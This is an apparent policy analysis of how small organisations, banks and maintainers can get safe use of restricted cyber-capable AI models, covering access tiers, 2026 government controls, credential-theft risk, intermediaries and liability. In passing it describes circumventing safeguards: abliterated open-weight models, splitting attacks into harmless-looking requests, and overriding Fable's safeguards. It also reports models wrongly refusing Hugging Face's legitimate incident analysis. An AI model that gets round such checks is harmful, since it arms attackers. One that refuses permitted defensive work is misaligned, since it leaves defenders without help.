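| Specialized Access | A limited group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Work with the fewest blocks | In depth, with the US government; Glasswing members transfer automatically |

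Defense Access is the realistic route for most small organisations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI breaks down its users by size in its announcements, so it is unclear from them how many small organisations have used it. Interact Software, a fairly small company, has gained access, but one example is little evidence of how many others have tried and failed.

A lone maintainer can get Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks through Anthropic's lower tier, but normally can't get GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same terms. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, keeps the ordinary safeguards on both Astra models. Only Red members get them relaxed, and individuals can't apply for Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue.

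### What applicants have to show

In June, Anthropic didn't say what security it expected of new Glasswing partners, but its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists requirements for Defense Access applicants. Applicants must attest that they use a second factor at login, and their API keys expire every seven days. From 15 December 2026, their login must resist phishing and they must replace long-lived API keys with temporary credentials.

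These rules suit the incidents of 2026, in which thieves mostly used copied keys. Following them costs little money, but a volunteer who has always pasted a key into a settings file may need help to replace it. An attestation still depends on the applicant telling the truth.

An organisation has to supply its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying may have to take a live selfie. A volunteer project that isn't a legal entity can't supply those organisational details, but Anthropic lets maintainers and independent researchers with a paid plan apply as individuals.

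Applicants need more than good security to be admitted. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A small company can't change its country's laws, even if it can buy security keys. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which presumably favours the maintainer of a shared library over a charity seeking only to protect itself.

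Both developers offer money to some of those who could not otherwise afford the models. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to its own effort, and that eligible local governments, non-profits and maintainers can register for access, training and technical help. Registering is only an expression of interest, and the form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that it guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

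### The US government's role in June

In June 2026 the US government took over some of the decisions about who can use restricted models. President Trump signed an order on 2 June setting up voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days for advanced models before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, officials acted after reports that users could override Fable's safeguards, and they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it switched the models off worldwide.

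Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first. OpenAI didn't name them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The company called the arrangement temporary and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

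The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. For the last few days before that, a small number of approved organisations could use Mythos, the less guarded model, while nobody could use Fable, the public version. A small firm that had started to check its code with Fable was therefore worse off than an approved infrastructure company, even though Fable was the safer model.

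Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risk beyond those already posed by publicly available models, some of them Chinese. If he is right, the ban deprived defenders of a tool while denying attackers very little. O'Brien doesn't describe the research in enough detail for a reader to judge whether Stamos is right.

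Congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." When Mondaq's article appeared, the government hadn't published the standards or procedures for its reviews, so an organisation seeking approval had no way to prepare. OpenAI's chief executive could discuss the release with the commerce secretary, but the owner of a small software firm would be unlikely to get such a meeting.

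The June controls also affected companies that were already customers. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the company IO, points out in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that many businesses rely on models from a few providers and have seldom tested how they would manage without them. A large company can pay for a second supplier and keep staff who know both systems. A small foreign organisation that gains access to a restricted model would be wise to keep a way of working without it.

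### Small banks and their suppliers

The largest American banks got an early warning about Mythos Preview that small banks did not. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five systemically important banks about it, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners.

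American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that community bankers worried about protecting themselves while large banks had a head start. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) approached Glasswing members and officials at the Treasury and the White House. It also set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states.

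In response to this concern, the order of 2 June directs federal agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals, state and local authorities and local utilities gain access to security tools, including frontier models. ICBA welcomed the order, but the article's headline overstates its effect, because an agency can help a small bank with its application but the developer still decides whether to accept it.

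A small bank may need help from its software vendors more than it needs access to a model. A bank that buys its software usually can't repair a flaw in it, whatever model it uses to find one. It needs the vendor to find the flaw, fix it and tell the bank. Independent Banker's *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* warns that a bank may not have enough time to protect its systems if the vendor is slow to notify it. Most rural hospitals and town councils probably depend on vendors in the same way.

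Anthropic's decision in May to let Glasswing partners share their findings may matter more to these organisations than access to the model. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that partners can now pass what they find to community and regional banks outside the programme. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, who had pressed for the change, argued that "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others." The article doesn't describe any duty on partners to warn these banks.

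### What each extra user adds to the risk

The first argument for admitting few users is that the risk of theft grows with their number. If each of *n* organisations has the same probability *p* of having its access stolen in a given year, and thefts are independent, the probability of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Organisations with access | If each has a 1% chance per year | If each has a 0.1% chance per year |
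|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Both rates are invented, because nobody has published a real one. But any developer that admits thousands of customers should expect to lose some credentials, even if each customer is careful.

The assumptions behind the table are also doubtful. Organisations don't have equal odds, since one may give the model to five people and another to 5,000. Their losses aren't independent when they share a supplier. If 1,000 customers all reached a model through one gateway with a 1 per cent chance of a break-in, the chance of any loss would be only 1 per cent, but an intruder could gain the access of all 1,000 customers. The Fireworks breach resembled that more than a series of separate thefts.

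The table also leaves out thefts that don't involve a customer. The unapproved users of Mythos Preview reportedly gained access through a contractor on the first day, when Glasswing had only about 50 partners.

Because a developer can cancel a stolen login, the harm depends on how many logins thieves steal, how long they use each one and what it lets them do. The chance of at least one loss would be the right measure if customers held the model weights instead.

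If each of 50 organisations has a 1 per cent chance per year of being the source of a theft, a developer can expect one theft every two years. If each theft lasts two weeks, as the unapproved use of Mythos Preview did, thieves can use the model for an average of seven days a year. With 1,000 organisations at the same rate, the average rises to 140 days, counting overlapping thefts separately. But if the developer reduces the rate to 0.1 per cent and catches each theft within two days, the average for 1,000 organisations falls to at most two days a year, making the larger programme safer than the smaller one.

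Such improvements may be hard to achieve. To admit 20 times as many organisations without giving thieves more time, a developer could make thefts a quarter as likely and notice them five times as fast. Weekly key expiry helps with the second. It's harder to say what would make thefts less likely, especially once thieves know small customers have something worth stealing.

A developer can also limit what someone can do with a stolen login. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that each require a multi-stage cyber operation. Anthropic ran five attempts at each challenge under each account type's safeguards.

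| Type of account | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

On this test, a thief with a Defense Access login would complete about one operation for every eight that a thief with a Red Team login could. That is a good reason to admit many more organisations to the lower tier than to the higher. But the figures come from Anthropic's test of its own filters, and a patient thief might split an operation into requests that look harmless. Someone who used the model only to find flaws, and carried out the attack with other tools, might also get more from the lower tier than these results suggest.

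### When the safeguards stop the defenders

Small organisations face many of the same attackers as large ones but have fewer people to respond, and safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. To understand a break-in, defenders often have to work out what the intruder's program does. A filter can't easily distinguish them from attackers based only on malicious code and a request to explain it.

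OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. CBS News reports that the company tried to reverse-engineer parts of the attack with leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempt to exploit a flaw and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because its business is sharing such models. A charity with no technical staff probably couldn't have done the same.

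OpenCode's investigation in October is the better example for small organisations. Similar refusals had slowed it, and admission to the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, was enough to speed it up, because OpenCode needed an ordinary model that didn't refuse its requests rather than one with more dangerous capabilities.

The two incidents show that the timing of admission matters, though they can't show how often this happens, and an investigation without AI is slow but possible. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is quick for a waiting list but slow for a victim whose attacker still has access to its systems. Organisations that expect to need such help would do better to apply before an incident, though small ones are probably the least likely to think of it.

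A software maker without access to restricted models loses less than these cases might suggest, because the public models can still do much of the useful work. Anthropic lets all its customers use its public models to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before.

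The restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding flaws, but only modestly so in the one published comparison. Help Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic's models looked for 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent, a difference of about 150 flaws. The models' training data might have included some of the flaws, which would make both scores too high.

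New flaws are a better test. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. At that rate, a company with 60 serious flaws in its product would have about ten that only Mythos could find. An attacker with a model as good as Mythos would need only one of them.

### How long the capability stays scarce

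In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. That would be roughly 8 to 14 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, had already matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated network by May, but OpenAI can still block people from using it.

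Open-weight models matter more to attackers because nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy. Altering a model so that it stops refusing requests is called abliteration, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the term "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

Moonshot AI claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and American agencies were writing about Kimi K3 by 8 September, so the open model caught up on that task within about three months. But the result is Moonshot's own, the task isn't hacking, and the company concedes that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall. It seems plausible that open models lag closed ones in attack skills by a few months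 to a little over a year.

When an open-weight equivalent of Mythos arrives, small defenders will get it too. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open weights can provide them. Some signatories make money from open models, but Hugging Face's experience supports their argument. Still, an attacker can start with the first exploitable flaw in a product, while a defender has to find and fix all the serious ones and distribute the fixes.

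The delay therefore mainly helps those who can use it to repair their software. Glasswing's first partners began in April, and Anthropic opened Defense Access to small software makers in October. If open models reach the level of Mythos Preview in December 2026, the early end of Anthropic's forecast, the first partners will have had eight months to prepare and the small software makers two. Organisations take a median of 43 days to repair a critical flaw that attackers are known to be using, according to Verizon. For customers to install fixes in time at that pace, a small company admitted in October would have to find its flaws and write the fixes within about two and a half weeks.

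## Ways to serve small organisations without handing them the keys

A small software company that gets access to a restricted model in October and then spends two weeks setting up temporary credentials may have almost no time left for repairs. The company needs a list of the flaws in its software, along with fixes that work, but it may not need access to the model, because someone else could run it and guard the credential.

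Five arrangements could achieve at least part of this, and an organisation could combine them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the credential for the model | What the small organisation must still protect | Who else sees its data | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace hosted by the developer or a cloud provider | The host; staff have only logins | Logins, and any findings staff copy out | The host and the developer | The organisation | A thief with a login can question the model |
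| Security firm or sector body that runs the model for many members | The firm or body | Its code and its copy of the findings | The firm or body, and the developer | Clients, members or a grant-giver | One break-in exposes many clients |
| Findings-only service | The developer, or the maker of a security product | Logins, the connection to its code, and findings | The service's operator and the developer | The organisation or a sponsor | The service misses flaws, or the findings leak |
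| More guarded model on general sale | The organisation, but its key opens only what anyone can buy | The key, a spending limit and findings | The developer | The organisation | Filters block honest work or miss an attack |
| Funding for basic security | Nobody, because no model is involved | Everything it protected before, with better tools | Whoever advises it | Government, developers or industry | The money runs out |

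### How far each one exists

In a hosted workspace, the model and the customer's code are on the host's computers, and the customer's staff log in to use them. The host also keeps the API key, so no programmer has one to paste into a file. OpenAI's Daybreak comes fairly close. A company can use it in a workspace for ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the workspace's owner can turn it on only for chosen staff. But the company must first pass OpenAI's review, Codex also runs on employees' own machines, and staff can copy whatever the model finds. A stricter workspace that let out only approved repairs is a proposal, and so is running the model in the customer's building, which would need the sealed hardware that RAND proposed for model weights.

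A security firm can do more of the work. OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak customers serve outsiders, so security firms have to join a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names IBM, KPMG, NCC Group and Sophos among the members and specifies that access to the model stays with the partner. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lets partners either build the model into a product that shows customers only selected results, or have their trained staff operate the model and give the client the outcome. OpenAI gives no prices and describes the buyers as enterprises, so it is unclear how many small organisations could afford these services.

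A sector body could do the same for its members, but this is still a proposal. The nearest example is a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American body that gives thousands of public organisations threat warnings and help with incidents. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the pilot as combining access to Daybreak with training for a first group of public bodies and water systems. OpenAI doesn't describe MS-ISAC running the model for them. Having a sector body run it would probably suit small water companies better, since many of them presumably use the same products, and one skilled team could check those products for everyone.

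Some services already give users a model's security findings without giving them access to the model. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it, and that the risk is much lower when the user can receive only a security alert or a suggested repair. Since 21 August 2026, its Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code without letting them question the model. Anthropic is also working with security companies to use Mythos 5 in their products in the same way.

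Some volunteer projects also get help with repairs. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits check findings, write and test fixes, and let the maintainers decide what to accept. OpenAI says 41 projects are under review. cURL and Python were among the early participants, according to ITPro.

A customer who receives only findings can still do harm. Each finding in Claude Security explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Security*. Customers may scan only code that they own and have the right to scan, but a thief with another company's code is unlikely to obey that rule, and the help page doesn't mention any check of ownership. Anthropic therefore still needs to know who its customers are.

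A more guarded model on general sale requires the least trust. Claude Fable is one example, and OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Astra with its ordinary safeguards for reviewing and repairing code. A stolen key costs its owner money but gives the thief nothing they couldn't have bought. However, the model may refuse to help a small organisation investigate a break-in.

A charity that buys all its software has no code to scan, so it would gain more from installing updates promptly and improving its logins and backups. Most of the new money pays for access to models instead. OpenAI wants recipients to use its $1 billion of subsidised access and support within six months. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a separate agreement with the US government that gives public bodies half-price usage and free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month.

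Even $1 billion is modest when spread widely. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 of them shared the money equally, each would get $5,000, which is less than the US Department of Defense's estimate of what a yearly self-assessment at its lowest level costs a small contractor. OpenAI isn't trying to help all of them, but the comparison suggests that credits alone won't cover much of the need.

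One proposal is a fund that would pay for login keys, new computers or a security officer shared by ten charities, either as a step towards using restricted models or as a substitute for using them. Some of the help could be very cheap. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked an open collection of trusted AI security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective of the tasks they considered.

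### A 15-person maker of hospital software

Suppose a company with 15 employees, six of them programmers, sells ward-management software to 40 hospitals and wants to use a restricted model to check its code. The services discussed in this section are real, except for the stricter kind of hosted workspace.

Under any arrangement, the company should first search its code repositories for patient records used as test data and for passwords to hospitals' systems. A repository keeps its old versions, so the company has to remove the records from the history as well as the current version. It also has to replace every password it finds.

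| | Direct access | Hosted workspace | Findings-only service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company has to secure | The API credential, logins, the machines and agents that use them, its code and the findings | Logins, the computers staff log in from, its code and any copies of findings | Logins, the connection to its repositories, any tokens for reading findings, its code and the findings |
| What its staff, or a thief using their access, could leak | Use of the model, code and findings | Use of the model until someone closes the session or account, code and findings | Code and findings, but not free use of the model |
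| What the developer or host could leak | The code sent to the model, and its answers, for as long as it keeps them | Everything in the workspace | The code it scans, the findings and the description of the product |

If a company has direct access to the model, the worst outcome of a leak is that a thief could use its credential to attack other organisations. A hosted workspace removes the credential that programmers are most likely to leave exposed, but a thief who takes over a logged-in laptop can still ask the model anything the programmer could.

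The company could use Claude Security for the findings-only route. It would need an Enterprise plan, a premium seat for each user, and credits to pay for usage. An owner installs Anthropic's app on GitHub and chooses which repositories it may read. If the code is hosted elsewhere, the company has to supply an access token, which is another credential to protect.

The company can then limit what each employee may do. The View role only lets a person read findings, while the Triage role also lets them update a finding's status and start a fix. The company could give two programmers the Triage role, keep full control for one manager and give nobody else access. It can also have Claude Security announce new findings in Slack or Jira, which many firms use for messages and for tracking work. But if the announcements include details, everyone with access to those tools could learn how to break into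 a product that 40 hospitals use.

The findings-only service seems the best of the three for this company, because it wants to repair its own code and doesn't need a model that will carry out attacks. But the scan may not show whether a flaw is exploitable in a particular hospital. To find out, the hospital could hire a security firm that already has access to a less restricted model and authorise a test.

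### Many clients behind one door

The main objection to intermediaries is that they put many organisations' secrets in one place. The unapproved use of Mythos Preview, reportedly through a contractor, and the Fireworks breaches are evidence that shared suppliers fail. Shared software fails too, as when malicious code got into LiteLLM. Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to Fortune (2026), so the code could spread widely even though it was removed within hours of its discovery.

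Storing many firms' findings in one place doesn't necessarily increase the average loss. If each of 200 small firms has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its findings to a thief, an average of two firms lose them each year. If one intermediary holds all 200 sets of findings and has the same 1 per cent chance of a break-in, the average is still two, but all 200 firms lose their findings at once, about once a century. An intermediary with good security staff might cut its chance to 0.2 per cent, and the average to 0.4 firms a year. However, 200 lists of flaws are worth far more to a thief than one, so the intermediary may face attackers who would have ignored its clients.

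The disaster is also worse than 200 separate losses, because all the firms would need emergency repairs in the same week and their customers, such as hospitals, would be exposed at the same time.

Separate accounts are the best protection against this. The intermediary can give each client its own storage and encryption key, and let an analyst open a client's files only while working for that client. If each break-in exposed only ten clients, an intermediary with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break-in, twice that of the small firms, would expose an average of 0.2 firms a year. These rates are invented, but they show that limiting how far an intruder can get may matter more than small improvements in keeping intruders out. The separation also has to apply to the intermediary's own administrators, since the Fireworks intruders reportedly used internal credentials.

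Limits per user similarly restrict use of the model. An analyst's account could work only on repositories that a client has registered, with a daily cap on scans. A partner with advanced access needs such limits more than its clients would, because its staff can use a model with fewer safeguards.

An intermediary can also keep less data. In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's API website. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the hackers got the names, email addresses and locations of some API users, but no prompts or payment details, according to OpenAI. A security firm has to see code to scan it, but it can delete the code afterwards, and its copy of the findings once the client has them.

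Clients can't check any of this from outside. An independent auditor could log in as one client and try to reach another client's files, which would reveal more than reading the intermediary's security policy. Small clients can't each pay for such a test, so the developer could require it of any intermediary it partners with and share the results with the clients.

### Who pays for a leak

OpenAI lists identity checks, agreed limits on testing, logging and human oversight among the possible safeguards for partners' work. Its announcement does not cover who pays if a partner loses a client's findings.

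One sensible proposal is to make each party pay for the failures it could most easily have prevented. The developer would pay if its systems leaked, or if it left a credential working after someone reported it stolen. The intermediary would pay for break-ins to its systems and misuse by its analysts. The client would pay if a thief used a login the client had failed to protect, or exploited a flaw the client knew about and had time to fix.

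A leak may harm someone other than the software maker. If a thief uses a leaked finding to shut down a hospital, the hospital will probably claim against the 15-person firm that made the software, because its contract is with that firm. The firm then has to recover the money from the intermediary. Service contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees, so a firm that pays the intermediary $20,000 a year might recover $20,000 of a $1 million claim.

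Removing the cap would not be enough, because if all 200 clients faced claims of that size, the total would be $200 million, and a medium-sized security firm would go bankrupt long before paying it. The developer could require its partners to carry insurance, although insurers may be reluctant to cover 200 losses with one cause. An insurer that did agree would have good reason to insist on separate accounts.

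It can also be hard to prove who leaked a finding, since the client and the intermediary may both hold copies and blame each other. Small differences between the copies could help identify the source, like the identifying marks in the leaked LLaMA and Mistral files. Logs of who opened each finding would also help. Identifying the source doesn't undo a leak, so the main benefit of liability is to give the intermediary a reason to prevent one.

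### What the small firm may object to

**Dependence.** OpenAI's subsidy lowers the cost of defence, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that it also embeds OpenAI's products in the organisations that accept it. An organisation that comes to rely on free credits may find it hard to leave when the credits run out. Anthropic offers eligible Enterprise customers up to $25,000 a month in credits for Claude Security, for two months at most, and the offer ends on 31 December 2026. After that, customers pay for every token.

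The government's shutdown of Anthropic's models in June is another reason for caution. A small firm can protect itself a little by setting a spending limit, and by regularly exporting its findings and keeping its own record of repairs so that another service could take over without starting from nothing. The firm should also try a second scanner once before it needs one.

**Confidentiality.** To rate a flaw correctly, a scanner needs information about how the product is deployed and who can reach it. Claude Security keeps this in a written description that customers can extend with their own documents. That description would be almost as useful to an attacker as the findings. Claude Security also doesn't support zero data retention, under which Anthropic would keep nothing. Customers who require it can use a separate plug-in, but the plug-in uses whichever models their accounts already include,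 so they may lose the Mythos scan.

Using a security firm means more people see the code, and some of them may also work for a competitor. The hospital software maker could ask the firm to name the analysts and set a date for deleting the maker's files. The software maker's customers may well ask the same questions. A health-sector source quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* counts third-party risk and vendor oversight among the basics that still matter.

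The objection that there are **too few people to do the repairs** is probably the most serious of the three. Anthropic itself describes verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws as the bottleneck. In a Linux Foundation announcement, Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, claims that fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months have a fix. His company sells help with this problem, but the number of new findings makes a large backlog easy to believe.

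If a scan of the hospital software found 60 serious flaws and each took a programmer two working days to confirm, repair and test, the work would occupy all six programmers full-time for four weeks. Claude Security suggests repairs, which should shorten the work, but a person has to review each one. The 40 hospitals then have to install the update.

A list of flaws that nobody fixes may leave the firm worse off. Attackers could steal it, and a hospital that sues can point out that the firm knew about the flaw. The firm could limit the danger by scanning the internet-facing parts of its product first, and starting on the next part only after it has repaired the worst flaws.

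Some of the flaws will be in open-source components, which the firm can't sensibly repair alone. Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative, aims to coordinate confidential repairs with the components' maintainers, so that one fix reaches everyone who uses them. For the firm's own code, a grant to pay an experienced contractor for a month of repairs could help the hospitals more than free credits for another scan.
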